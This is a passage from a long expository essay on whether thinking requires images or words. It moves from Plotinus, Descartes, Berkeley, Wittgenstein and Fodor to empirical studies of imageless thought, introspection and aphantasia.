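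Emilsson's view seems to fit best because it allows for both the complexity and the denial in V.5.1. The dispute also affects how much we could learn about a thought from its image. If Sorabji is right, the logos may only have to express a structure that the thought already has. If Lloyd or Emilsson is right, the division into subject and predicate first appears when the logos unfolds the thought. What we notice would then differ in form from the thought, much as a description of a landscape has a sequence that the landscape itself lacks.

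### Whose thought it is, and how anyone could know of it

All this concerns Intellect, but in IV.3.30 Plotinus says that human beings are always thinking. He can say this because he believes that part of the human soul remains with Intellect. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* of Hutchinson's *Plotinus on Consciousness* (2018), that higher part uses no images, whereas people in bodies grasp the forms in images, "spread out" so that judgments can express them. Emilsson also says that discursive reason works with representations, which it receives from the senses and from Intellect. So apart from the odd remark about *dianoia* in I.4.10, Plotinus could agree with Aristotle that a person working through a proof needs images or words. They would still disagree about whether that person is also thinking in another way, without images or words.

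It can make sense to believe in thoughts that their thinkers don't notice, because we can infer them from their effects, such as the carpenter's well-made joint or the reader's knowledge of the plot. In such cases, we can compare someone who had the thought with someone who didn't. We can't do this for the constant thinking Plotinus describes, because he holds that everyone does it all the time, even when asleep or delirious. He derives it from his theory of the soul, and the four steps in IV.3.30 explain why we don't notice it if it exists. Modern reports of imageless thought wouldn't confirm it either, since the people who make them are aware of the thoughts they describe.

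In IV.8.1, Plotinus writes that he has often woken up out of the body, become one with the divine, and then come down from Intellect to discursive reasoning, puzzled at how he could have descended. Taken at face value, this is a first-hand report of conscious intuitive thought. But he wrote it from memory, and he holds that we remember a thought only through what the image-making power has received. His memory therefore can't show that the experience itself was free of images.

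## Modern philosophical arguments about images, words and thought

René Descartes gives an example that anyone can try, whereas Plotinus relied on an experience that few people claim to have had. In the Sixth Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes compares thinking of a triangle with thinking of a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides.

### The thousand-sided figure

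When Descartes imagines a triangle, he understands that it has three sides and also sees the three lines as if they were in front of him. He understands just as easily that a chiliagon has a thousand sides, but he can't see them in the same way. Out of habit he may picture something. It is a confused figure, though, and he would picture the same thing for a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides. The argument is roughly this:

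1. We understand what a chiliagon is and how it differs from a myriagon.
2. Our image of a chiliagon, if we have one, is no different from our image of a myriagon.
3. Whatever is the same in both cases can't be what distinguishes the two thoughts.
4. So understanding what a chiliagon is doesn't consist in having an image of it.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. If the corners of a regular chiliagon lie on a circle with a radius of one metre, its sides never stray more than about 0.005 millimetres from the circle. Yet we can work out its angles exactly. Lines from one corner to the others cut a figure with $n$ sides into $n-2$ triangles, so its angles add up to

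$$(n-2)\times 180^\circ,$$

which is 179,640° for a chiliagon and 1,799,640° for a myriagon. As Descartes says, the confused figure is no use for finding out such things.

But someone doing this calculation may well picture a pentagon cut into three triangles, or the numerals 1,000 and 10,000, which look and sound different. These images distinguish the two thoughts, although they don't resemble the two figures. Descartes could answer that a numeral is useless to anyone who doesn't know what it means. That is true, but it shows only that an image isn't enough for the thought, not that the thought could occur without one. The argument also depends on what Descartes notices in his own mind, so it isn't evidence against images he is unaware of.

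Descartes also claims that he would still be the same mind without imagination, and that imagination probably depends on the body. Elsewhere he places imagination on the surface of the pineal gland, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *From the Hellenistic to the Early Modern Era*. The chiliagon doesn't support the first claim, because it shows only that understanding can succeed where imagination fails, not that understanding would survive the loss of imagination. People with aphantasia, who report no voluntary imagery, are more relevant to that claim.

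### The general triangle

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), assumes that we think with ideas and treats these much like images. His target is John Locke, who had written that it takes some skill to form the general idea of a triangle. Such a triangle can't be right-angled or oblique, and its sides can't be equal or unequal. It has to be "all and none of these at once". Berkeley invites his readers to look for an idea like that in their own minds, and clearly expects them to find none. One can turn his point into an argument against images:

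1. Any image of a triangle has a particular shape.
2. The thought that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles is about triangles of every shape.
3. So nothing in the way the image looks makes the thought general.

Berkeley would accept this conclusion, because he thinks an image becomes general by standing for other things of the same sort. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half may draw a black line an inch long to stand for all lines. Like Aristotle, Berkeley says that a proof about one triangle holds for all triangles if it doesn't rely on that triangle's particular angles or sides.

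Berkeley's account explains how a particular image can be used in a general proof, but not what makes the same image stand for all triangles on one occasion and only for right-angled ones on another. In a passage he added later, Berkeley says that we can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or sides. But a thinker who can do that already has some grasp of what it is to be triangular, which the image alone can't have supplied.

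One could also deny premise 1, but that wouldn't help much. People can picture a tiger without picturing a definite number of stripes, so perhaps they can picture a triangle without definite angles. But something would still have to make that blurred picture a thought about triangles and not about three-cornered hats.

Berkeley concedes that when we read or talk, we mostly use names as we use letters in algebra, where we can calculate correctly without thinking at every step of the quantity each letter stands for. He applies this even to the strictest reasoning. So on his view, a train of thought can continue in words without mental pictures.

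### The man on the hill

In a note to section 139 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick. He asks whether it wouldn't look just the same if the man were sliding downhill in that position. The following argument combines this note with a step from the sections around it.

1. The same picture can show a man climbing or a man sliding.
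2. Thinking that he is climbing is different from thinking that he is sliding.
3. So the picture doesn't settle which of these someone is thinking.
4. A further picture of how to take the first one doesn't settle it either, because people can take the further picture in different ways too.

Step 4 comes from Wittgenstein's example of a cube. Suppose someone hears the word "cube", pictures a cube, and then points to a triangular prism. The prism seems to conflict with the picture, but the picture fits it under a different method of projection. The person might also picture a diagram of the right projection, with lines connecting two cubes, but there is more than one way to apply that diagram too. Wittgenstein adds that it makes no difference whether the picture is in the mind or on paper.

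A natural reply is that our own images aren't ambiguous to us. *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures* (Nyíri, 2006) quotes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who says that if the images of the man were his, he "would know what they represented". No doubt he would, but since the two images look alike, he must know this from something other than how they look, which is what the argument was meant to show.

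Nyíri also criticizes the philosopher Jerry Fodor for repeating the part about sliding but leaving out the end of the note, where Wittgenstein says he needn't explain why we don't describe the picture that way, though a Martian might. Nyíri takes Wittgenstein to mean that many pictures are unambiguous in practice because we share customs for using them. The text supports this reading, since Wittgenstein goes on to distinguish normal cases from abnormal ones.

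Words, like pictures, can be understood in more than one way. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and when his teacher objects, he says he went on in the same way. The words "add 2" don't rule out his reading any more than the picture rules out sliding. By the same argument, no sign determines by itself what someone is thinking, even a sign in the brain that nobody is aware of. Wittgenstein looks to training and regular use for what the sign leaves undetermined. A person could accept this and still believe that every thought comes with an image.

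### The blunt pen and Mr Ballard

Later in the book, Wittgenstein takes up the question whether one can think without speaking. He suggests saying, "Yes, this pen is blunt. Oh well, it'll do." One should say it first with thought, then without thought, and finally have the thought without the words. It is hard to know how to follow the last instruction. He compares it to singing a tune with expression and then trying to repeat the expression without singing. His reasoning seems to be this:

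1. If thinking were a process that goes on alongside the words, we could leave out the words and carry on with the process.
2. When we try to do that, we don't find any such process to carry on with.
3. So what distinguishes thoughtful speech from thoughtless speech isn't a process alongside the words.

Premise 1 is doubtful, because blushing is a process even though nobody can blush on request. And if thinking is an unconscious process, we wouldn't find it by looking for it. So the exercise counts, at most, against a conscious thought that runs alongside the words like a second voice.

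Wittgenstein doesn't conclude that all thinking needs words. He seems to count it as thinking when a writer tests the point of the pen, makes a face and carries on writing with a gesture of resignation. But the writer, like Plotinus's carpenter, is looking at what he is working with.

Wittgenstein is more cautious about a story reported by the psychologist William James. A deaf man named Ballard recalled that two or three years before he began to learn written language, he had asked himself how the world came into being. James took this as evidence of thought without speech. Wittgenstein wants to ask Ballard whether he is sure that he has translated his wordless thought correctly. He says he doesn't know what we can conclude about the past from such a recollection, though he doesn't accuse Ballard of misremembering.

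A boy might be puzzled by the sky and years later, when he has language, remember his puzzlement as a question about the origin of the world. This possibility is a good reason not to rely on the exact wording of Ballard's account, but a much weaker reason to doubt that he was thinking about anything. Even if his memory was perfect, he may have thought in pictures or gestures, so the story is no evidence of thinking without images.

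### Why understanding can't always take another step

Suppose we understand a word by calling up an image. Then the same question comes up about the image.

1. An image helps us understand a word only if we understand the image.
2. We understand anything only by calling up an image of it.
3. So to understand one word, we would have to call up an endless series of images.
4. We can't do that, but we do understand words.
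5. So premise 2 is false if premise 1 is true.

In a passage from the *Blue Book* (notes from 1933–34) quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Blue Book*, Wittgenstein describes someone sent to fetch a red flower, who might carry a red image in his mind and compare the flowers with it. But if you tell him to imagine a red patch, he surely doesn't have to imagine one beforehand as a pattern for the one he is about to imagine. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it.

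The argument works equally well with "word" or "symbol in the brain" in place of "image". But a defender of images can reject premise 1, because an image might affect what we think without our having to interpret it, much as a pain makes us pull back a hand. Caston reads Aristotle's phantasmata this way. So the regress refutes only the claim that every act of understanding depends on an earlier one, not the claim that every thought involves an image.

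### Fodor's language of thought

Most of these objections wouldn't apply to a symbol that we aren't aware of, that doesn't look like anything and that we don't have to interpret. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that we think in such symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes them as a mental language, Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. Someone who infers that Moby Dick is a mammal goes from the Mentalese sentences for "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to the Mentalese sentence for "Moby Dick is a mammal". On this view, the Mentalese sentences are part of the thinking, and any English words that also go through the person's head are extra.

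Fodor and his allies argue that Mentalese exists because of what it would explain. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if both thoughts contain the same three symbols in a different arrangement. We can also think of John's daughter, his daughter's daughter and so on, limited only by memory and attention, because we can keep combining a limited stock of symbols.

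Logical relations are especially hard to express in images. The negation of a map isn't a map, and there is no picture of "either Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled". One could draw two scenes with a line between them, but the line would be a symbol for "or", not part of a likeness. This is a serious objection to the claim that thoughts consist only of images, but not to a mixture of formats, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls widespread in cognitive science and which Fodor himself suggested.

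The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that beliefs match stored sentences so neatly. He had heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for predicting the program's moves, but nothing in the program stood for that sentence. People likewise believe there are no elephants on Jupiter without having considered it. Fodor replied that his theory covers only thoughts that play a part in a mental process, and that a thinker can follow a rule without representing it. That seems right, but it means some of what guides our thinking isn't a step in it.

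Critics pose a dilemma about how we understand Mentalese, which Laurence and Margolis (1997) set out in detail in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*. If we understand it as we understand English, we need yet another language to do so, and the regress returns. If we understand it in some other way, we might have understood English that way from the start, and Mentalese is unnecessary. Fodor's defenders choose the second option, saying that we think in Mentalese and never read or interpret it. Laurence and Margolis point out that this would make Mentalese unnecessary only if the sole reason to believe in it were to explain how we understand English. Its supporters have other reasons, such as the ones about John and Mary. This reply to the regress argument is convincing, but the case for Mentalese then depends on how good those other reasons are.

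Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether people think in a language-like format. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The best game in town* (2023), survey several branches of psychology and conclude that representations with language-like features, such as logical operators and separate parts, recur across them. A commentary on their article, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), counters that Mentalese, the proposed language of thought, may be a useful simplified description of processes that don't really meet its requirements.

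### Perceptual symbols

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou tried to restore the role that Fodor had taken from perception. In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), he notes that many researchers by then considered perceptual theories of knowledge hopeless, because they assumed that such theories treat the mind as a recording device. He denies that perceptual theories have to treat the mind this way. When we perceive something, he says, selective attention picks out part of the perceptual state and stores it in memory. To think about the thing later, the brain partly re-enacts the state. Other theories, as Barsalou (2003) explains, hold that the brain converts what it perceives into a different format, such as a list of features. In 2002 the philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a view similar to Barsalou's, that we think with representations derived from perception.

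Barsalou's perceptual symbols can be unconscious. He holds that a perceptual state always has an unconscious neural part and that conscious experience is optional, so neither the chiliagon example nor a person who reports no imagery would refute his view. He can also follow Berkeley's suggestion about triangles, because selective attention lets people store a triangle's three-sidedness without its size. But as in Berkeley's account, something still has to determine what the stored fragment stands for.

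Barsalou explains "not" through comparison. Someone simulates a balloon above a cloud, looks at the sky, and finds that the simulation doesn't match. This plausibly explains how we discover that there is no balloon, but it is less clear how it would cover "if there is no balloon, the race is off", where the thinker isn't comparing anything with the sky. If Barsalou is right, though, Aristotle was right on an important point, because all our thinking reuses what perception leaves behind, whether or not we notice any image.

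### Whether thoughts have a conscious character of their own

Carruthers combines parts of both views. In *The Centered Mind* (2015), he argues that conscious thinking always uses sensory-based material, such as visual images and inner speech, while our judgments, decisions and intentions stay unconscious. His main argument is based on working memory, the system that keeps a few things in mind at once. He argues that it works by directing attention to sensory areas of the brain, so only something with a sensory part can enter it. Concepts can enter with an image, as the meaning does when we hear a sentence, but not alone.

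Carruthers thinks that saying to yourself "I'll take the early train" isn't a decision, though it feels like one. The sentence leads to action only if you also want to do what you have told yourself you will do, and that further process is unconscious. On his view, we learn about our own attitudes by interpreting such sentences and images, usually so fast that we don't notice. As in Plotinus's mirror, we are not aware of the thought itself. But Carruthers's images do affect thinking, because they make information available to other parts of the mind, which can then produce the next image.

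One could reply that "deciding" just means sincerely saying something like "I'll take the train" to oneself, whatever else has to happen afterwards. On this view, the decision is conscious after all. Such sentences do seem to settle the matter in everyday life, and whether they count as decisions may depend more on how we use the word than on anything about working memory.

Other philosophers reject his conclusion because they believe thoughts have a conscious character of their own, apart from any images, words or feelings that come with them. Galen Strawson imagines a monolingual Englishman and a monolingual Frenchman listening to the same news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different, and Strawson attributes the difference to the Frenchman's understanding. His opponents answer that the Frenchman also hears where each word begins and ends, pictures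 what the newsreader describes, and perhaps feels alarm. To isolate the understanding, one would have to keep all of that the same, and nobody has shown how.

David Pitt argues from self-knowledge instead. He says we can usually tell straight away what we are thinking, and that this would be impossible if each thought didn't feel different from every other. Carruthers has another explanation, that we interpret ourselves quickly and without noticing. Pitt needs to show that we know our thoughts more directly than that, and it isn't enough that our knowledge seems direct.

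In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a man who writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another who suddenly says that he can go on. The second man may have thought of the formula $a_n = n^2 + n - 1$, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have felt only that it was easy, or felt nothing in particular. The formula could also occur to someone who didn't understand it. Wittgenstein asks why an experience should be the understanding, even if everyone who understood the series had it.

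Someone who believes in conscious thought can accept that understanding a number series is more than an experience, since it includes being able to continue the series, and still hold that grasping the rule feels like something. But then the feeling doesn't guarantee that the thinker has grasped the rule, because a person may feel sure of it and still get stuck at the next number.

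## Reports and tests of people who think without images

Descartes described his confused mental picture of a chiliagon and assumed that his readers would picture it in much the same way. The English scientist Francis Galton checked such assumptions by asking people what they could see in their mind's eye.

### Galton's breakfast table

For *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Galton asked people to think of their breakfast table as it was when they sat down that morning. He asked how bright the picture was, whether all the objects were sharp at once, and whether the toast and mustard had their natural colours. He then ranked the replies of 100 men by vividness. At least half of the men were distinguished in science or other intellectual work. The man ranked first answered, "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy." Those in the middle had a fairly clear picture that was dimmer than the real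 scene. The man ranked last wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it."

Some men near the bottom of the list remembered a great deal. Number 89 had only a dim picture, but he could list the split herrings, the broiled chickens and the green plates with stiff pink flowers, and he knew where everyone had sat. Number 95 couldn't visualize anything while awake, yet he drew people and places weeks after seeing them, correcting his drawings by trial and error. If these reports are accurate, people can remember how something looked without picturing it.

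Galton also concluded that scientists as a class have weak imagery, perhaps because it fades in people who think abstractly, but this seems to be wrong. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins, in *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* (2006), repeated his study with modern scientists and students and found no scientist who lacked imagery completely. They also say that the replies Galton published don't support his claim.

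A more basic difficulty is that two people with the same experience may describe it differently. Number 96 would speak of a "mental image" only as a figure of speech. Galton had no way to find out whether the man had no image or had one but thought "see" was the wrong word for it.

### The Würzburg experiments

Twenty years later, a group of psychologists around Oswald Külpe at the University of Würzburg tried to get better reports by using trained participants and questioning them straight after a short task. Mayer and Orth (1901) had participants hear a word, reply with another, and describe everything that had gone through their minds in between. Mayer heard "metre", had a peculiar experience that he couldn't describe any further, and said "trochee". Mayer and Orth were two of their own four participants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* points out. This was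 normal at the time, but psychologists today would worry that such participants find what they expect.

Karl Marbe, another member of the group, had people make simple judgments and looked for an experience that turns a thought into a judgment, but he didn't find one. When he pointed at an object and asked what it was, Külpe answered "an ink bottle" as if by reflex.

Henry Watt thought Marbe had looked too late, so he gave his participants an instruction in advance, such as to name a part of whatever the next word stood for. At first they repeated the instruction to themselves. After a few rounds it no longer came to mind, but their answers still followed it. Narziss Ach gave the example of a card showing the figures 6 and 2. People think of 8, 4 or 3 depending on whether they have prepared to add, subtract or divide, and they seldom think of the instruction when the figures appear. Ach also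 held that a fast reader can be aware of what "bell" means without imagining the sight or sound of a bell.

Karl Bühler (1907) set harder problems. He asked Külpe, for example, whether our thought can grasp the nature of thought. Külpe said yes after six seconds. He reported that he had suddenly thought of Hegel's objection to Kant and had known exactly what it was, without any words or images. The word "Hegel" came to him only afterwards. Because participants like Külpe could say precisely what they had thought but reported no image that could have represented it, Bühler concluded that some conscious thoughts have no sensory character at all. Others called this imageless thought.

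Wilhelm Wundt, who had taught Külpe, objected to the method. The participants described each thought after it was over, so they had to remember it and might be reconstructing it. The experimenter's questions could also suggest what to report. Wundt called the studies "counterfeit experiments", no better than everyday self-observation.

Edward Titchener, an American psychologist who had also studied under Wundt, accepted the method but not the results. He accused the Würzburg participants of describing what their thoughts were about instead of the experience itself. In his view, someone who looks at a rectangular table from one end should report a trapezoid, because that is the shape the table projects onto the eye. Külpe, for example, had named an objection of Hegel's without describing what it was like to think of it. Dürr, one of the two participants Bühler relied on most, later agreed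 that his own reports had stated his thoughts without describing them.

Titchener and his students ran similar experiments and reported faint images and slight muscular tensions where the Würzburg group had reported nothing sensory. Titchener reported an image even for the word "but". He had once sat behind a lecturer who used the word with great emphasis, and ever since, his feeling of "but" had included a glimpse of a bald head and a black shoulder.

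More training couldn't settle the dispute. If Külpe reported no sensation and Titchener's student reported a tightness in the throat, Titchener could say that Külpe had missed it. Külpe could answer that the student had learned to search until he found a sensation, or that the tightness merely accompanied the thought. Deciding between them would have required a way to detect the sensation without asking the person who had it. Each laboratory trained its participants according to its own theory, so training made the reports within a laboratory agree without making them more likely to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporaries noticed that both laboratories had found what their directors expected, and many psychologists lost confidence in introspection.

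The two sides were closer than the quarrel suggests. Titchener denied that there are conscious thoughts made of something non-sensory, but he accepted that a person can understand something without an image or any other conscious sign of it. He said he sometimes recognized a shade of grey with nothing in his mind except the grey. Ach's example with 6 and 2 shows that an instruction can control what someone thinks next after they are no longer conscious of it. This holds whichever side was right, because it depends on the answers people give and not on how they describe their experience.

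### Reports about causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases in which people were wrong about why they had done or thought something. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% chose the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

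Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution was to set one swinging. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident, and most of them then solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees, and that this image came to him together with the complete solution. He could not have known whether the hint gave him the solution and the image only accompanied it, or whether the moving cord made him think of monkeys and the image then gave him the solution.

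Nisbett and Wilson distinguish between knowing what is in one's mind and knowing what caused it. They accept that people can often report their sensations and what they are attending to, so their cases don't show that Külpe was wrong to report no image. But the cases undermine a claim that many people find obvious, that they can tell from experience that their images or inner speech produce their thoughts.

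### Thoughts caught by a beeper

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades trying to make reports of experience more reliable. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) describes his method. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day, and they note down what they were experiencing when the beep began. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through about six of these moments with them, asking about words, pictures or anything else without assuming that any were present. Participants usually repeat this on several days and get better at it. The method reduces but doesn't remove the memory problem that Wundt complained about.

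Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, used the beeper with 30 students and examined ten moments from each. They found inner speech in 28% of the moments and visual images in about a third. In a little under a quarter they found what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. (A moment can contain several of these at once.)

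One participant, Evelyn, was watching a television commercial for the internet provider NetZero and wondering how much cheaper it was than Cox Cable. When the interviewer asked whether the thought was in words or pictures, Evelyn said she was "just thinking about it". She worded the thought slightly differently each time she repeated it. Hurlburt and Akhter count this as evidence that the thought had no words, because people who report inner speech usually repeat the same words. They also say that such thoughts come all at once, without a subject followed by a predicate. In this respect, the thoughts resemble Plotinus's intuitive thought.

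Critics suspect that Evelyn misdescribed her experience. She might have said words to herself and remembered only the gist, in which case her wording would vary too. Or she might have inferred the thought, as Carruthers's theory of rapid self-interpretation would suggest. She knew what she was watching and what she paid for, and "I was wondering about the price" would explain her interest. Hurlburt and Akhter reply that people confidently distinguish these thoughts from hunches, feelings and bodily urges. They also point out that the commercial didn't mention Cox Cable. So Evelyn didn't get the thought from the commercial alone, but she could still have inferred it from what she knew about herself.

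Even if all these reports are accurate, they describe only what people experience. Hurlburt and Akhter take no position on whether words or images exist outside experience. Unsymbolized thinking would refute the claim that every conscious thought comes in images or words, but not theories such as Fodor's or Barsalou's, which allow for unconscious symbols.

In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019) instead used a questionnaire, asking 260 students to estimate how often they had each kind of experience. The averages were 68% for inner speech, 66% for images and 38% for unsymbolized thinking. The difference in students can hardly explain the gap between 68% for inner speech here and 28% with the beeper method. Either people greatly overestimate how much they talk to themselves, or the beeper method misses a lot of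 inner speech. Until someone finds out which, statements such as "I nearly always think in words" aren't good evidence of how a person thinks.

### Turning shapes and scanning maps

From about 1970, psychologists began to study images by timing people. Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight participants pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes. The participants had to decide whether both drawings showed the same object from different angles. When they did, the time people took rose in a straight line with the angle $\theta$ between them, roughly as

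$$t(\theta) \approx 1\ \text{second} + \frac{\theta}{60^\circ\ \text{per second}}.$$

People needed about two seconds when one object was turned 60° from the other, and about four when it was turned 180°. They said they had imagined one object turning until it matched the other, and the times fit this description.

Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser (1978) ran a similar experiment on distance. Their participants memorized a map of an island with a hut, a well, a tree and other landmarks. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark and imagined a black speck flying to another. This took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map.

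Kosslyn explained such results by a picture-like format in the brain, in which the distance between two parts of the representation stands for the distance between two parts of the object. Zenon Pylyshyn thought the brain uses something closer to a description. He argued that participants know a speck takes longer to fly farther, and make their imagined speck do the same. In his own experiments, people pictured a map and said in which compass direction one landmark lay from another, and they took no longer to answer when the landmarks were farther apart.

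Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) answered part of this objection. They showed people a few dots, removed them, and then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. Nobody told the participants to imagine or scan anything, but their response times still rose with the distance from the arrow to the dot. This makes it less likely that they were only following instructions. It doesn't prove that the format is picture-like. John Anderson had argued in 1978 that response times alone can't show this, because a theory that assumes a different format can usually predict the same times by also assuming different operations on it.

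Pylyshyn didn't deny that people have the experience of seeing an island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this experience from a picture-like representation in the brain, and from a representation of any kind that produces the experience. Kosslyn and Pylyshyn disagreed about the representation, and either could have accepted that the experience itself does nothing. Researchers had to test people who don't have the experience to find out whether people need it.

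### Testing people who report no images

In 2015, Adam Zeman, Michaela Dewar and Sergio Della Sala described 21 people who said they had never been able to visualize, and named the condition aphantasia. Most of the 21 did have images in dreams, and about half had involuntary flashes of imagery, so they mainly lacked voluntary imagery. They could answer when asked how many windows their homes had, and said they just knew, or remembered, or used a model that wasn't quite visual. Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, puts the share of people with aphantasia at about 1 to 4%.

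These people may really lack images, or they may only describe them differently, as Galton's number 96 perhaps did. One test uses binocular rivalry. If one eye sees red horizontal stripes and the other sees blue vertical ones, people usually see only one pattern at a time. According to *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2025), people who imagine one of the patterns beforehand become more likely to see it. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, 16 people with ordinary imagery saw the pattern they had imagined in 61.3% of trials. For 14 people with aphantasia, the figure was 52.6%, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. Mock trials showed no sign that either group favoured the imagined pattern in its answers.

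Pupil measurements give a similar result, and pupils are harder to control at will. Lachlan Kay and colleagues (2022) found that people with ordinary imagery had smaller pupils when they pictured bright shapes than when they pictured dark ones. The 18 people with aphantasia showed no such difference, though their pupils reacted normally to real light. Their pupils also widened more when they tried to imagine four shapes than when they tried to imagine one, which suggests they were making an effort.

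So the reports reflect more than differences in vocabulary, at least for groups, but the tests are much weaker for individuals. In *Why indecisive trials matter*, reported vividness explained only about 9% of the variation in an improved rivalry score.

People with aphantasia can do mental rotation tasks, so picturing the objects isn't necessary. The most striking case is MX, a man who suddenly became unable to picture even his wife's face. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture on memory research, compares him with ten people of similar age and occupation. It reports that MX was as accurate as they were, but while their response times rose with the angle of rotation, as is usual, his barely changed between 40° and 160°. He said that he compared the angles between parts of the objects. This method was slower overall, but how far an object had turned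 made little difference to the time it took.

People with lifelong aphantasia also do well on mental rotation. Zoë Pounder and colleagues (2022) compared 20 of them with 20 people without it and found no difference in accuracy, though those who reported no imagery at all were slower. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) tested a larger group, who were slower than people with imagery but more accurate. Unlike MX, this group took longer for larger angles, as people with imagery do. So the steady rise in response time with angle that Shepard and Metzler found isn't a reliable sign that someone is picturing the object turning.

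Results on memory are more mixed. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024), people with aphantasia perform normally on simple tests of visual working memory but worse when they have to retain fine detail. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) had 61 people with aphantasia and 52 others draw rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed the objects just as accurately and added fewer that hadn't been there. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* reports a similar result for eyewitnesses with aphantasia, whose accounts were less complete but no less accurate. Milton and colleagues, in *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* (2021), found that people with aphantasia scored normally on standard memory tests but were markedly worse at recalling events from their own lives and imagining scenes.

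*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* notes that people with aphantasia don't report trouble understanding language. They react less emotionally than other people to frightening stories, but not to frightening pictures. Mental images seem to affect how strongly a story moves someone and how much detail they retain, but they don't seem necessary for following the story.

These results show that people can rotate a shape or remember where the furniture stood without experiencing an image. MX also comes close to the case missing from Aquinas's argument about injuries, because he lost his voluntary imagery late in life and little else, and he went on thinking. But his success doesn't show that images play no part in the thinking of people who have them. A person may lose one way of reaching an answer and keep another, as in the example of 17 × 24. MX's flat response times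 suggest that he used a different method from the people he was compared with, so they may really have turned a picture in their minds.

People who think without images may still go through intermediate steps. MX went from one angle to the next. Others may use words or imagined hand movements. Phillips suggests that people with aphantasia lack images of what objects look like but still have spatial imagery, a sense of where things are. That would explain why Bainbridge's participants got the positions right but left out the colours.

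### The case for unconscious images

Another explanation is that people with aphantasia use visual images but aren't aware of them. Nanay (2020), in *Unconscious mental imagery*, argues that imagery can be unconscious, and that at least some people with aphantasia have imagery of this kind. He points out that most experiments on imagery, including the famous ones, don't take the participants' experience into account. If he is right, normal performance by people with aphantasia is not evidence that they think without images.

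The rivalry and pupil results count against the simplest version of this idea. If the images were the same as other people's except for being unconscious, they should affect what people see next and how their pupils react. On average, the tests find little or no such effect. The images could still exist in a weaker or altered form, and researchers have looked for them mainly with brain scans.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people while they tried to imagine striped patterns. They trained a computer program to identify the pattern from activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process input from the eyes. The program did this equally well for people with and without aphantasia. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a press release from some of the researchers' university,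 describes the result as images that remain unconscious.

But the activity differed in two ways from that of people who visualize. A pattern on the left normally activates the right side of the visual cortex, whether someone sees it or imagines it. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine it, the left side responded more strongly. Also, when Chang and colleagues trained the program on people who were looking at the patterns, it could recognize imagined patterns only in the group with ordinary imagery. In people with aphantasia, the activity that distinguished one attempt from another didn't resemble the activity produced by seeing the patterns.

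For this reason, Scholz, Monzel and Liu deny that the activity is unconscious imagery in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* (2025). That seems right if an image must resemble a perception. Someone who calls any representation in the visual cortex an image can disagree, but then "people with aphantasia think in images" means little more than that their visual cortex is involved when they think. A program could also succeed by detecting where people direct their attention, or the effects of a thought such as "red, vertical".

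Memory experiments provide somewhat better evidence that visual activity is useful even without experienced images. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, people with strong and weak imagery briefly remembered a picture, and the researchers could reconstruct it from activity in the visual cortex equally well in both groups. The quality of the information in that activity also matched how precisely people remembered. *Aphantasia*, a study of three people with aphantasia, likewise found that the visual cortex carried information about the direction of stripes they were holding in memory during an 11-second delay.

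But the person may not use the information that a program can extract. Activity in the visual cortex might only reflect a memory that other parts of the brain maintain. Researchers could test this by disturbing the visual cortex with magnetic pulses while people with aphantasia do a memory or rotation task. If the participants then made more of the mistakes expected from losing visual detail, the activity would be one cause of their answers.

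## Thinking when speech is blocked, lost or absent

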